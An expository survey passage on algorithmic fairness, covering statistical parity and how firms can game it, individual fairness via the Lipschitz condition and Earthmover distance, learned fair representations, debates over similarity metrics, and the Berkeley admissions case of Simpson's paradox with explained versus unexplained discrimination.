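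By that definition, the firms in Zarsky's account count as non-malignant. They invite enough minority candidates to satisfy the auditors and don't much care which ones. The label seems too lenient, because the firms could have identified the strong candidates in both groups but did so in only one. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) attributes the unfairness of such a case to the use of a different and arbitrary rule for women, and that description fits whether or not anyone hoped the women would fail. Indifference may also be the most common of these faults, because it saves effort and an audit that only counts candidates doesn't discourage it.

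Subset targeting can also happen because the HIV advertiser is hostile to people with AIDS or finds them unusually profitable. An advertiser motivated by profit has still picked out a vulnerable group that parity was supposed to hide, even if it acted without ignorance, carelessness or ill will.

### How well the replies work

Defenders of parity can object that no sensible firm would behave like the one in the interview example. Dwork and colleagues partly agree, calling the behaviour "senseless" and describing the decision-maker as willing to cut off its nose to spite its face. Engineers who build parity into a model do not usually choose people this way either. For example, Zemel and colleagues describe a method by Kamiran and Calders (2009) that equalises the groups in the training data by changing some negative labels in the protected group to positive ones. It starts with the candidates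 who have the highest estimated probability of a positive label.

This is a fair answer to the malicious version of the prophecy, at least where malice harms the firm itself, but often it doesn't. If the firm in the example has only 20 vacancies, it can fill them all with qualified people from group A, and its discrimination wastes only 20 interviews. The answer doesn't help with the other examples, because the firm that selects economists is already looking for good candidates and the profit-seeking advertiser is already serving its own interests. Even the relabelling method goes wrong if its ranking relies on an attribute that means something different in group B. The method used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that adds up the evidence from each attribute separately. A single such classifier, trained on both groups, gives a degree in economics the same weight in each.

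The definition has this gap even when the firm acts in good faith. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists among parity's deficiencies that a rule can satisfy it without selecting the most qualified people within each group. Requiring the rule to select them would rule out both the deliberately bad and the random selections in the table, provided that the firm can tell who is qualified.

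Another defence is that the selection is at fault, not the parity. Without a parity requirement, the firm in the interview example could have interviewed nobody from group B, and the 30 qualified applicants would have been no better off. This defence is entirely convincing in the economics example, because the firm got equal rates by coincidence and removing the coincidence would help no one.

That argument is less convincing where somebody is enforcing parity. The firms in Zarsky's account had a reason to invite weak minority candidates because auditors were counting interviews. A firm that excluded group B would otherwise have had to explain an interview rate of zero, but now it has a respectable rate and 20 failed interviews to cite against the group. Parity also affects who loses in the HIV case. An advertiser would target all HIV-positive people if it were free to, but one that must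 keep to the average rate will drop those it values least, so Dwork and colleagues expect the errors to fall on HIV-positive people who do not have AIDS.

Another defence of parity is that people can game other fairness measures too. Räz argued in an earlier paper that this is true of equalized odds, among others, and in 2023 he proved it of individual fairness, the alternative that Dwork and colleagues offer. But some measures are easier to game than others, and *Machine learning fairness notions* observes that masking, or hiding discrimination behind an acceptable statistic, is particularly easy with parity. The interview example suggests why. Parity ignores qualifications, so the firm can fill its 20 places for group B with anyone. Under equalized odds it would have to invite 20 of the 30 qualified people in group B, as it did in group A. It could still leave out, say, the ten who are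 women, but not all 30. To check for equalized odds, however, an auditor must know which of the 160 rejected applicants were qualified.

Defenders of parity can best reply that the examples are sound but don't count against parity as one requirement among several. Dwork and colleagues say only that parity is insufficient "by itself", and later in the same paper they impose it together with a rule for treating similar members of a group similarly. Zemel and colleagues call it "an important property" and build it into their system. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues and found the case against parity "rather weak". In his 2023 paper, he shows that a rule can be fair to individuals by Dwork and colleagues' definition and still create a gap between groups, and concludes that parity must be enforced separately.

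This reply works against all three examples, but it concedes a lot. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* distinguishes two uses of measures like parity. An auditor who tests a system for bias treats the measure as necessary for fairness, assuming that a fair system would pass. An engineer who adds it as a constraint when training a model treats it as sufficient, assuming that a model that passes is fair. The three examples refute only the engineer's assumption. The auditor's assumption has other counterexamples, because a fair decision fails the test in both the case of the perfect predictor and that of the therapy for a congenital disorder described by Hertweck and colleagues.

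Fleisher proposes treating such measures as evidence whose weight depends on what else one knows about the case. In the interview example, a malicious firm that expects an audit will produce equal interview rates as reliably as a fair one, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from the rates about which kind of firm it is. Equal rates would be stronger evidence of fairness if the firm had not expected an audit. In either case, the auditor would learn far more by reading the CVs of the 40 people the firm invited.

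## Treating similar people similarly, and attempts to have both

Statistical parity does not specify which members of a group receive the favourable decision. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness to address this. They expressed it as an inequality that a computer can check, and worked out when a rule that satisfies it also gives two groups equal rates of favourable decisions.

### The Lipschitz condition

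The definition starts with a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between two people, x and y, for the purpose of one particular decision. Distances run from 0, for people who are alike in everything that matters, to 1, for people who could hardly be more different. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the letter d for the decision rule itself, but here the rule is M, and M(x) is the set of probabilities it gives person x. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

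D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D is total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. The requirement to treat similar people similarly is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the output can't change faster than the input.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores wealth, so the distance between them is only 0.01. A model trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a score of 0.9 and the poorer one 0.7, a difference twenty times what the condition allows.

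The condition also rules out sharp cut-offs. Suppose a lender measures distance by credit score, with each point counting as 0.01, and approves everyone who scores 650 or more. Applicants with 649 and 650 are only 0.01 apart, but the first is certain to be refused and the second is certain to get a loan. To comply, the lender must let the chance of approval rise by at most one percentage point per point of score, for example from zero at 600 to certainty at 700. The lender can do this by drawing the cut-off at random. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses random cut-offs for cases where applicants can alter their records to improve their chances. Because sharp cut-offs break the condition, Dwork and colleagues define fairness for randomised decisions.

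But some cut-offs seem perfectly fair. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a principle of this kind would forbid a minimum driving age. A minimum age would be allowed only if two people born a day apart counted as complete opposites under the metric.

Dwork and colleagues also consider measuring D by ratios instead of differences, which they borrow from differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people in a database. This version is stricter about small chances. A 1% chance and a 2% chance are far apart because one is double the other. If all distances are finite, a rule can't give anyone a zero chance of an outcome unless it gives everyone a zero chance of it.

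### Finding the best rule

A bank that refuses everyone satisfies the Lipschitz condition, just as it satisfies statistical parity. Fleisher calls the college version of this "universal rejection" and argues that it shows similar treatment can't be the definition of fairness, since able applicants could rightly complain. Dwork and colleagues avoid such useless rules by taking the decision-maker's interests into account. They define L(x, a) as the loss from giving person x outcome a, and look for the rule with the smallest average loss among those that satisfy the condition.

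This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities, and both the average loss and the fairness constraints are linear in them. There is one fairness constraint for each pair of people, so a bank with 1,000 applicants has 499,500 constraints.

The program can be illustrated with the imaginary bank, which has 400 applicants with high incomes, 300 with middle incomes and 300 with low incomes. Of the high earners, 90% would repay a loan, compared with 70% of the middle earners and 50% of the low earners. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $100 and a default costs it $200. A loan then earns $70 on average from a high earner and $10 from a middle earner, and loses $50 on a low earner. With no constraints, the bank would lend to everyone with a high or middle income and make $31,000.

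Now suppose a regulator sets the distance between two applicants equal to the difference in their chances of repaying. High earners are 0.2 from middle earners and 0.4 from low earners, and middle earners are 0.2 from low earners. The best rule under these constraints lends to every high earner, 80% of middle earners and 60% of low earners. The bank makes $21,400. It would like to lend to fewer low earners, but under this metric it would also have to turn away profitable customers.

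The decision-maker doesn't need to see the applicants' records. Dwork and colleagues use the example of an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, with names such as "White Picket Fences", so that the bank Capital One could choose which credit card to show them. They suggest that the network, as a trusted holder of the data, should sort people in a way that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. If the bank sees only the category, its decisions will also satisfy the condition, because further processing can't increase the difference between two people's chances.

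The condition blocks the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which qualified applicants had a 67% chance of an interview in group A and no chance in group B. If the metric puts all 60 qualified applicants at distance 0 from one another, they must all have the same chance. A firm with 40 interviews can give each of them a 2/3 chance and unqualified applicants no chance, provided that the metric places unqualified applicants at a distance of at least 2/3 from qualified ones. On average the firm will interview 20 people from each group, so it also achieves parity.

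A single pair of people is enough to prove that the malicious firm broke the rule. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that a fairness standard is individual partly because it compares people and any violation can be proved with finite evidence. That evidence has to be the probabilities, because a single refusal proves nothing when decisions are made by lottery.

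The protection depends on the quality of the metric. If the metric compares applicants by degree subject, the firm that selects economists passes, even though the talented people in group B studied engineering. The firm fails only if the metric places an engineer from group B close to an economist from group A, and such a metric has to use group membership.

### When individual fairness brings parity with it

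The bank's best rule lends to 86% of group A and 78% of group B. This gap of eight percentage points is the largest that any individually fair rule could produce, and the bank could have calculated that limit before choosing a rule.

The calculation uses the Earthmover distance. Picture each group as a heap of earth with a total weight of 1, spread out over the possible records. The Earthmover distance is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, when moving a weight h(x, y) from x to y costs that weight times the distance:

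d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

S and T are the two groups' distributions, and the sum runs over all pairs. In group A, 50% of applicants have high incomes, 30% middle and 20% low, while in group B the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Moving 20% of the weight from high to low, a distance of 0.4, turns A's distribution into B's and gives a total of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Dwork and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that the largest gap a Lipschitz rule can produce between two groups equals the Earthmover distance, provided that no distance exceeds 1. If the members of the two groups are paired off so that no one is left over, the gap between the groups' rates is the average difference in chances across the pairs. Under a Lipschitz rule, each pair's difference can't exceed the distance between its members, so the gap is at most the average distance within pairs. The pairing with the smallest average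 distance gives the tightest limit, which is the Earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues then use the duality of linear programs to show that some Lipschitz rule reaches this limit. With the ratio version of D, they could prove only that the limit holds, not that a rule can always reach it.

The theorem concerns the worst case. If the Earthmover distance is small, every individually fair rule comes close to parity. If it is large, some individually fair rules have a large gap, although others, such as refusing everyone, have none. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews later methods that use this kind of link, and notes that some can use individual fairness to guarantee group fairness under suitable conditions.

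Dwork and colleagues give a case where the guarantee fails. The protected group, here called B, makes up 10% of the population, and the metric divides people into two clusters according to something like credit score. In a population of 1,000, the numbers would be:

| Cluster | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High credit | 810 | 10 |
| Low credit | 90 | 90 |

Suppose the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. Making one group's distribution across the clusters match the other's means moving 80% of its weight a distance of 1, so the gap can reach 0.8. A lender produces this gap by showing an attractive loan offer to everyone with high credit and a worse one to everyone else, since 90% of group A but only 10% of group B would see the attractive offer.

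The Lipschitz condition allows a lender to offer better terms to people who are better able to repay, which may seem fair. It would equally allow a lender hostile to group B to replace the worse offer with an insulting message that drives customers away, losing 90% of group B and only 10% of group A. Individual fairness therefore doesn't stop a lender from cutting off a segment in which the protected group is over-represented, unless the metric puts that segment close to everyone else.

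Requiring parity as well doesn't help much. Let p be the chance that someone with low credit sees the attractive offer, and q the chance for someone with high credit. Group A's rate is 0.1p + 0.9q and group B's is 0.9p + 0.1q. These are equal only if p = q. So when the groups differ this much, a rule that satisfies both standards exactly has to ignore credit, which is what the lender wants to know about.

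### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity and enforcing individual fairness in full within each group, but relaxing it between the groups. They call this "fair affirmative action".

The procedure begins by matching group B to group A, giving each member of B a lottery over members of A. Across group B, these lotteries must pick every member of A equally often, or nearly so, and similar members of B must have similar lotteries. Among the lotteries that meet these conditions, the procedure chooses those that minimize the average distance between a person and their match.

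The next step changes the lender's losses. If x is a member of B who draws the match y with probability μₓ(y), the loss from giving y outcome a becomes

L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σ μₓ(y) L(x, a)

where the sum runs over group B. The lender thus takes into account that whatever it gives y, it will also give the people matched to y. The procedure then solves the original linear program for group A alone, using these losses, and treats each member of B in the way it treats a match drawn from that person's lottery.

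In the example, the ten members of B with high credit match with people in A who also have high credit. The 90 with low credit can't all match with people like themselves, because only 10% of group A has low credit. Each of them has an eight-in-nine chance of a high-credit match and a one-in-nine chance of a low-credit one. If the lender shows the attractive offer to everyone in A with high credit and to no one else in A, 90% of each group will see it.

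The procedure disadvantages the 90 people in group A with low credit, who have no chance of the attractive offer, while people in group B with the same credit have an 89% chance. Dwork and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz condition between the groups still holds "on average", with an expected violation no greater than the cost of the matching. This guarantee is reassuring when the groups are close together. Here the matching cost is 0.8 and the average violation is 80 percentage points, so the guarantee provides very little protection in the case that motivated the procedure.

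The matching prevents the lender from choosing the wrong members of group B. Dropping the condition between groups and requiring parity directly would be simpler, but it would allow that choice again. In the interview example, the closest match for a qualified applicant in group B is a qualified applicant in group A, at distance 0, so both have the same chance. *Fairness through matching* (2025) shows that every model that is fair to groups has an implicit matching between the groups. The malicious firm in effect matches group A's qualified applicants with group B's unqualified ones.

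Dwork and colleagues also suggest replacing the metric with the closest one under which the Earthmover distance between the groups is small, so that individual fairness leads to parity. This fits the view that existing measures miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. The strongest members of group B then count as similar to the strongest members of group A, even if their records look different.

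### Learning a fair representation

Dwork and colleagues' linear program finds probabilities for a fixed set of people, but gives no procedure for new applicants. It also requires a measure of how similar any two people are, which someone has to supply. Zemel and colleagues tried to address both problems by having a computer learn a new description of each person that would hide group membership and keep as much other information as possible.

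Their system describes people by their resemblance to a small number of prototypes. Each prototype is a point v_k in the same space as the records, like an invented person with an age, an income and so on. The system assigns a person to prototypes at random, favouring those nearby, by a formula called the softmax:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Z is the prototype that a person receives. Someone at distances of 0, 1 and 2 from three prototypes receives them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted outcome is the average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities.

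The system learns where to put the prototypes, what scores to give them and how heavily to weigh each attribute in the distance. It does so by minimising

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_z measures the departure from parity. It is the sum, over all prototypes, of the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of assignment. L_x is the squared error in reconstructing people's records from their prototypes, so it is large if the new description loses too much information. L_y is the error in predicting the outcome. The designer balances these terms by choosing their weights, A_z, A_x and A_y.

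No term in this formula requires similar people to be treated similarly. Zemel and colleagues rely on the softmax for that. It gives people in the same group nearly the same probabilities if their records are nearly the same. The system may weigh attributes differently for each group, so people with the same record but in different groups can get different probabilities.

If L_z is zero, the two groups' average predictions are equal, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the assignment probabilities. But a bank that lends to everyone with a prediction above 0.5 could still approve a larger share of one group, if that group's predictions are more tightly bunched just above 0.5.

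Zemel and colleagues tested the system on three sets of data:

| Data | People | What the system predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult income | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital that year | Age above 65 |

They compared it with ordinary logistic regression, a version of logistic regression that penalises discrimination, and Kamiran and Calders' method of relabelling the training data. They measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' average predictions. The new system reduced discrimination to very low levels on all three data sets and kept accuracy fairly high. The relabelling method did well on the Adult data but considerably worse on the much larger Health data.

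They measured individual fairness with a score called consistency. It compares each person's prediction with those of their neighbours, the people with the most similar records, then averages the differences and subtracts the result from 1. The printed formula uses the sum of the neighbours' predictions where it evidently should use their average. With five neighbours and a prediction of 1 for everyone, it gives 0.2 instead of 1. Among models chosen for low discrimination, the new system had the highest consistency on every data set.

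A high consistency score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure finds neighbours by their distance in the original data and so assumes that this distance is the right similarity metric, which nobody has established. A rule that gives everyone the same prediction gets a perfect score, and a lender that refuses everyone in one district would score well if most people's nearest neighbours live in the same district. Consistency can also penalise a fairer rule. If engineering is a sign of talent in group B but not in group A, the system can learn to weigh it differently in each group, but an engineer in B may then get a different prediction from an engineer in A with an almost identical record, which lowers the score.

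The evidence on hiding group membership is more direct. On the Adult data, the average probability of being assigned to any given prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.27 percentage points, so knowing only which prototype a person had drawn would reveal almost nothing about their gender. Seeing all of a person's probabilities might reveal much more. Suppose everyone in group A has a 50% chance of each of two prototypes, while half of group B is certain to get one and half is certain to get the other. The groups' averages are equal, but each person's probabilities reveal their group. Zemel and colleagues tried to predict group membership from the probabilities and found that accuracy fell much closer to chance, but they used a linear predictor, which can't detect a pattern like this one.

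They hoped an impartial body could create such a representation once and let many firms use it for different purposes. To test this, they removed age from the Adult data, trained the system to predict income while hiding gender, and then used the representation to predict age. Compared with a linear predictor using the original records, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%. The result is promising, but it comes from one new task on one data set.

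Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, object that prototypes are inflexible and lose too much information. Their system trains a generator, which compresses people's records, against a critic, which estimates the Earthmover distance between the groups' compressed records. The generator learns to reduce that distance while being able to reconstruct the originals. If it succeeds, Theorem 3.3 implies that any Lipschitz rule applied to the compressed records will come close to parity. But "similar" now means close together in the compressed data, so the guarantee to individuals still depends on a distance that a computer derived from whatever attributes were recorded.

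### The problem of the similarity metric

Dwork and colleagues call the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally it would reflect who is truly similar, but they expect that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They point out that lenders and universities already use metrics implicitly when they rely on credit scores or combine grades and test results. They also consider asking a panel of experts how similar some pairs of people are and inferring the remaining distances, but leave open how many pairs would be enough.

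The choice of metric strongly affects which lending rules count as fair. Under the regulator's metric, the imaginary bank's gap between groups could not exceed eight points, and its original rule of lending to all high earners, half of middle earners and no low earners was illegal. If the regulator had put neighbouring income levels 0.5 apart and the extremes 1 apart, the original rule would have been individually fair, even with its gap of 20 points. The Lipschitz condition does not favour either metric.

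*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) objects that defining a similarity metric would seem to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) goes further and doubts that there is a single thing to measure, because people have several incompatible ideas of what makes two individuals similar. An "agreed" metric would hide this disagreement. According to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), researchers had made little progress on eliciting a metric from people, and two notable later methods instead assumed a weighted distance between recorded attributes.

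Other researchers have tried to learn the metric from human judges, who may recognise unfair treatment even if they can't state a theory of it. Fleisher replies that judges have biases, often without knowing it. Averaging many judgments removes random errors, but not an error that most of the judges share. If most of them underrate the same school, adding more judges will make the result look more reliable without correcting it. Fleisher recommends checking any learned metric against group measures such as parity, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in aggregate.

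Fleisher's deeper objection is that the metric depends on moral judgments that individual fairness can't supply. He compares two universities whose admissions systems both take race into account. At one, racism on campus and in the job market makes Black students less likely to succeed, and the system learns to prefer white applicants. The other university's system adds points to Black applicants' test scores because of possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable metric, so anyone who thinks the second is fairer must have other grounds for thinking so.

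This argument succeeds against the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. It is less damaging to individual fairness as a method, as Fleisher acknowledges. Once people have made the moral judgments, they can record them in a metric and use the condition to identify decisions that violate them. A university that had to publish its metric would have to defend how it used race.

He also argues that for some decisions no metric can exist. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them, even after Claire retakes the test and gains 20 points. If being undecided means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, Claire's distance must be the same before and after the retake, since both times it equals Bridget's. But Claire's application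 has clearly improved, so her distance can't be the same.

The contradiction comes from using distance to measure merit. The Lipschitz condition needs only the distances between applicants. The committee could consistently put Bridget 0.05 from Claire both before and after the retake, and put the two versions of Claire 0.01 apart. It would then have to give all of them similar chances, which seems right for a choice this close. Fleisher's example does show how arbitrary the numbers are, since the committee would struggle to explain why it chose 0.05 and not 0.2.

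### Whether the two ideals conflict

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns traces much of the conflict to different assumptions about why groups differ, and argues that each assumption has its own pair of individual and group measures. Parity goes with a similarity metric that adjusts for disadvantage. People who attribute a gap to personal choices can instead use an unadjusted metric, or a group measure such as equal calibration, which requires a given risk score to be equally accurate in every group but allows the groups' rates to differ. The familiar conflict arises when people combine parity with an unadjusted metric.

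Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness is special because it treats people as individuals. An individually fair model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded attributes, so it too judges people by generalising from others like them. Treating someone as an individual would mean considering their particular case, including facts that no one thought to record. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, and Binns suggests that anyone who considers it essential should question whether to use a predictive model at all.

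Binns is right that a suitable metric can remove the conflict, and the Earthmover theorem shows that such a metric must place the groups close together. Suppose that one group's test scores are 150 points lower on average, and a university attributes 100 of those points to disadvantage. After it adds 100 points to that group's scores, a gap of 50 remains, and an individually fair rule may still admit the groups at different rates. The two ideals then coincide only if the university attributes the whole gap to injustice or treats the remainder as irrelevant to the decision. Many real disputes involve gaps with mixed causes, so some conflict will usually remain even when everyone agrees about the facts.

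A lottery satisfies both standards, so Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, considered only the most useful way to reach parity, which is to change a model's predictions as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. They proved that this adjustment violates the Lipschitz condition, however much one scales up the distances, unless the predictions already satisfy parity. For this proof, they assume that the adjustment must work for every possible prediction in every group.

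One of their examples, a college that predicts applicants' grades, shows why. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and women's predicted grade averages have the same spread as men's but are 0.2 higher. The best adjustment takes the man and the woman at each percentile of their own group and gives both the average of their two predictions. Every man gains 0.1 and every woman loses 0.1. A man and a woman who both started at 3.2 end up at 3.3 and 3.1. The distance between them was zero, so any multiple of it is smaller than the new difference of 0.2. Adding random noise with an average of zero doesn't help, because their expected results still differ.

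Both standards can be met if individual fairness is loosened. Xu and Strohmer consider a version in which people whose predictions are within ε of each other must receive results within δ of each other. The best adjustment meets this standard if it changes no prediction by more than (δ − ε)/2. For the college, if ε is 0.05, a δ of 0.25 allows the full adjustment. If δ is only 0.15, the college can make half of the adjustment, which leaves a gap of 0.1 between men and women. Under this looser standard, people with identical predictions may receive results that differ by up to δ, and someone has to choose δ.

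This result doesn't refute Binns, because its metric compares people by their predictions regardless of group and so is unadjusted in his sense. Xu and Strohmer say that parity achieved in this way treats people similarly if they hold similar positions within their own group, whereas individual fairness compares their positions in the whole population. Under a metric based on rank within the group, the man and the woman at the same percentile are at distance zero and receive the same result.

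Experiments suggest that the conflict also depends on how the groups differ. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) applied a tool that alters people's recorded attributes to make groups look alike. Individual fairness decreased more when the groups were initially further apart, especially when they differed in their averages rather than their spread. This fits the college example, since a difference in averages means that everyone in a group has to move in the same direction.

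Xu and Strohmer also argue that adjusting predictions in the most accurate way answers the objection about self-fulfilling prophecies, because it requires careful selection in every group. However, like Kamiran and Calders' relabelling, the adjustment depends on the model ranking each group's members correctly, which it won't do if a degree in economics means different things in the two groups.

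## Separating explained from unexplained differences between groups

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. With more than 12,000 applicants, the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, and a test of statistical parity would have counted it as bias against women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who analysed the admissions in *Science* in 1975, found that few departments admitted men and women at significantly different rates, and that about as many of these favoured women as men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After correcting for this, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

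The figures for the six largest departments show how this can happen.

| Department | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Women's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

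Berkeley admitted women at higher rates than men in four departments and at slightly lower rates in two, but women's combined admission rate was 15 points lower. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied elsewhere. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* repeats a textbook calculation that corrects for this by applying each sex's departmental admission rates to the same mix of applicants. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, so the calculation is better evidence that the 15-point gap was misleading than that Berkeley favoured women.

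In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Žliobaitė and colleagues cited the Berkeley admissions data to support their argument that forcing overall rates to be equal can be unfair to members of the other group. Methods for training fair models at the time aimed to equalize overall rates, so they treated every gap as discrimination.

### Two invented universities

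Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate the argument using an imaginary university with two programmes, medicine and computer science. It receives 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men. Medicine is harder to get into, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men apply for it. Both sexes do equally well on the entrance test. They assume that the choice of programme may justify a difference in admissions, a judgment they leave to the law or to experts in the field.

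The paper describes two versions of the university. In one, the interviewers treat men and women alike within each programme, and in the other they favour men.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Admission rate, unbiased university | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
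| Admission rate, biased university | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |

The unbiased university admits 240 women and 360 men. The 12-point gap comes entirely from applicants' choice of programme. At the biased university the gap is 22 points, and we can't tell from the overall rates alone how much of it is bias.

Overall admission rates can even favour the group that is being discriminated against. Suppose the biased university kept the same admission rates for men and women in each programme, but 800 of the women applied for computer science and 800 of the men for medicine. It would then admit 31% of women and 29% of men, although a woman's chances would still be ten percentage points lower than a man's in the same programme.

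### Splitting the gap

Write w_m(e) for the share of men who apply to programme e and r_m(e) for their admission rate there, with w_f(e) and r_f(e) for women. The overall gap is

D = Σ w_m(e) r_m(e) − Σ w_f(e) r_f(e)

where the sums run over the programmes, or more generally over the strata, the sets of people who share the same legitimate attributes. To find the explained part, imagine that each programme admitted men and women at a single reference rate r\*(e), while applicants kept their own preferences. The gap that remained would be

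D_explained = Σ [w_m(e) − w_f(e)] r\*(e)

The unexplained difference is the rest, D − D_explained, which Žliobaitė and colleagues call "bad" discrimination. Their reference rate is the midpoint between the men's and women's rates, which at the biased university is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained difference is then (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40%, or 12 points, which leaves 10 points unexplained.

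Substituting the midpoint into D − D_explained and rearranging gives a more intuitive formula:

D_unexplained = Σ ½[w_m(e) + w_f(e)] × [r_m(e) − r_f(e)]

The unexplained difference is a weighted average of the gaps within the programmes. Both gaps at the biased university are 10 points, so the average is also 10. But gaps in opposite directions cancel. If medicine favoured men by 10 points and computer science favoured women by 10, the unexplained difference would be zero, although both programmes discriminated. An auditor therefore needs to check each stratum as well as the total.

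### The choice of reference rate

The split depends on r\*(e), the rate that would have applied without bias, which nobody observes. One alternative to the midpoint is the pooled rate, the share of all applicants to a programme who were admitted. The biased university admitted 170 of 1,000 applicants to medicine (17%) and 430 of 1,000 to computer science (43%). The paper gives the second figure as 43% earlier, but misprints it as 440, or 44%, when discussing this alternative.

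| Reference rate | Medicine | Computer science | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 20% | 40% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Men's rate | 25% | 45% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Women's rate | 15% | 35% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Pooled rate | 17% | 43% | 15.6 points | 6.4 points |

The pooled rate for medicine is close to the women's rate, because most of its applicants are women, and the pooled rate for computer science is close to the men's. Bias against women therefore makes medicine look more selective than it is and computer science look less selective than it is. The difference between the two pooled rates grows from 20 points to 26, so 3.6 points of bias are counted as explained.

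Žliobaitė and colleagues justify the midpoint with a simple model of how discrimination happens. An interviewer scores each candidate objectively, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and admits everyone above a threshold. The share of men who gain admission through this bias is roughly equal to the share of women who lose it. In their simulations, test scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100 and the bonus is 5 points. An applicant to medicine should need a score above 80, but men need only 75 and women need 85. As a result, 25% of men and 15% of women are admitted, and the midpoint of 20% is the correct rate.

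The midpoint of the two groups' rates matches the correct rate because the scores are evenly spread. Suppose instead that the scores follow a normal distribution, that the correct threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and that bias lowers it by half a standard deviation for men and raises it by the same amount for women. Men then have a rate of 16% and women 2%. The midpoint is 9%, but the correct rate is 7%.

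A more serious difficulty is that the right reference rate depends on whether places are limited. If medicine has 170 places, bias affects who gets them but not how many people get in. An unbiased committee would have admitted 17% of each sex, so the pooled rate is correct. If the university admits everyone who meets a standard, bias against women reduces the number admitted to medicine, and the pooled rate is too low. The paper acknowledges that a fixed number may suit university admissions better, while a fixed standard suits loans and salaries. By that reasoning, 6.4 points may be the better answer for the paper's university example, though the midpoint would still be reasonable for a bank.

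### How equal overall rates overshoot

Suppose a regulator requires the unbiased university to achieve statistical parity, and the university responds by admitting 30% of each sex. It could admit 25% of the women who apply to medicine and 50% of those who apply to computer science, but 15% and 33.75% of the men. The total is still 600 students, 300 of each sex, but a man now has a worse chance than a woman in either programme. If scores are evenly spread from 1 to 100, the medicine programme rejects a man who scored 80 and admits a woman who scored 76.

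The university could avoid this by admitting 30% of applicants to each programme, which would give parity overall and within each programme. Medicine would have to take 300 students instead of 200, and computer science 300 instead of 400. With two programmes and groups that differ in their preferences, parity at both levels is possible only if the programmes are equally selective. A university that can't change how selective its programmes are must either accept the overall gap or treat applicants to the same programme differently.

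Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, give a smaller example. Eight men and eight women apply for a job, and the firm interviews the six applicants with the most experience, four men and two women. To interview three of each, it must replace a man with a less experienced woman. The journal version by Kamiran and colleagues uses education instead of experience. If many male applicants and few female applicants are highly educated, a firm that selects on education will accept more men, and the earlier methods "start reverse discriminating" when they remove the difference in acceptance rates.

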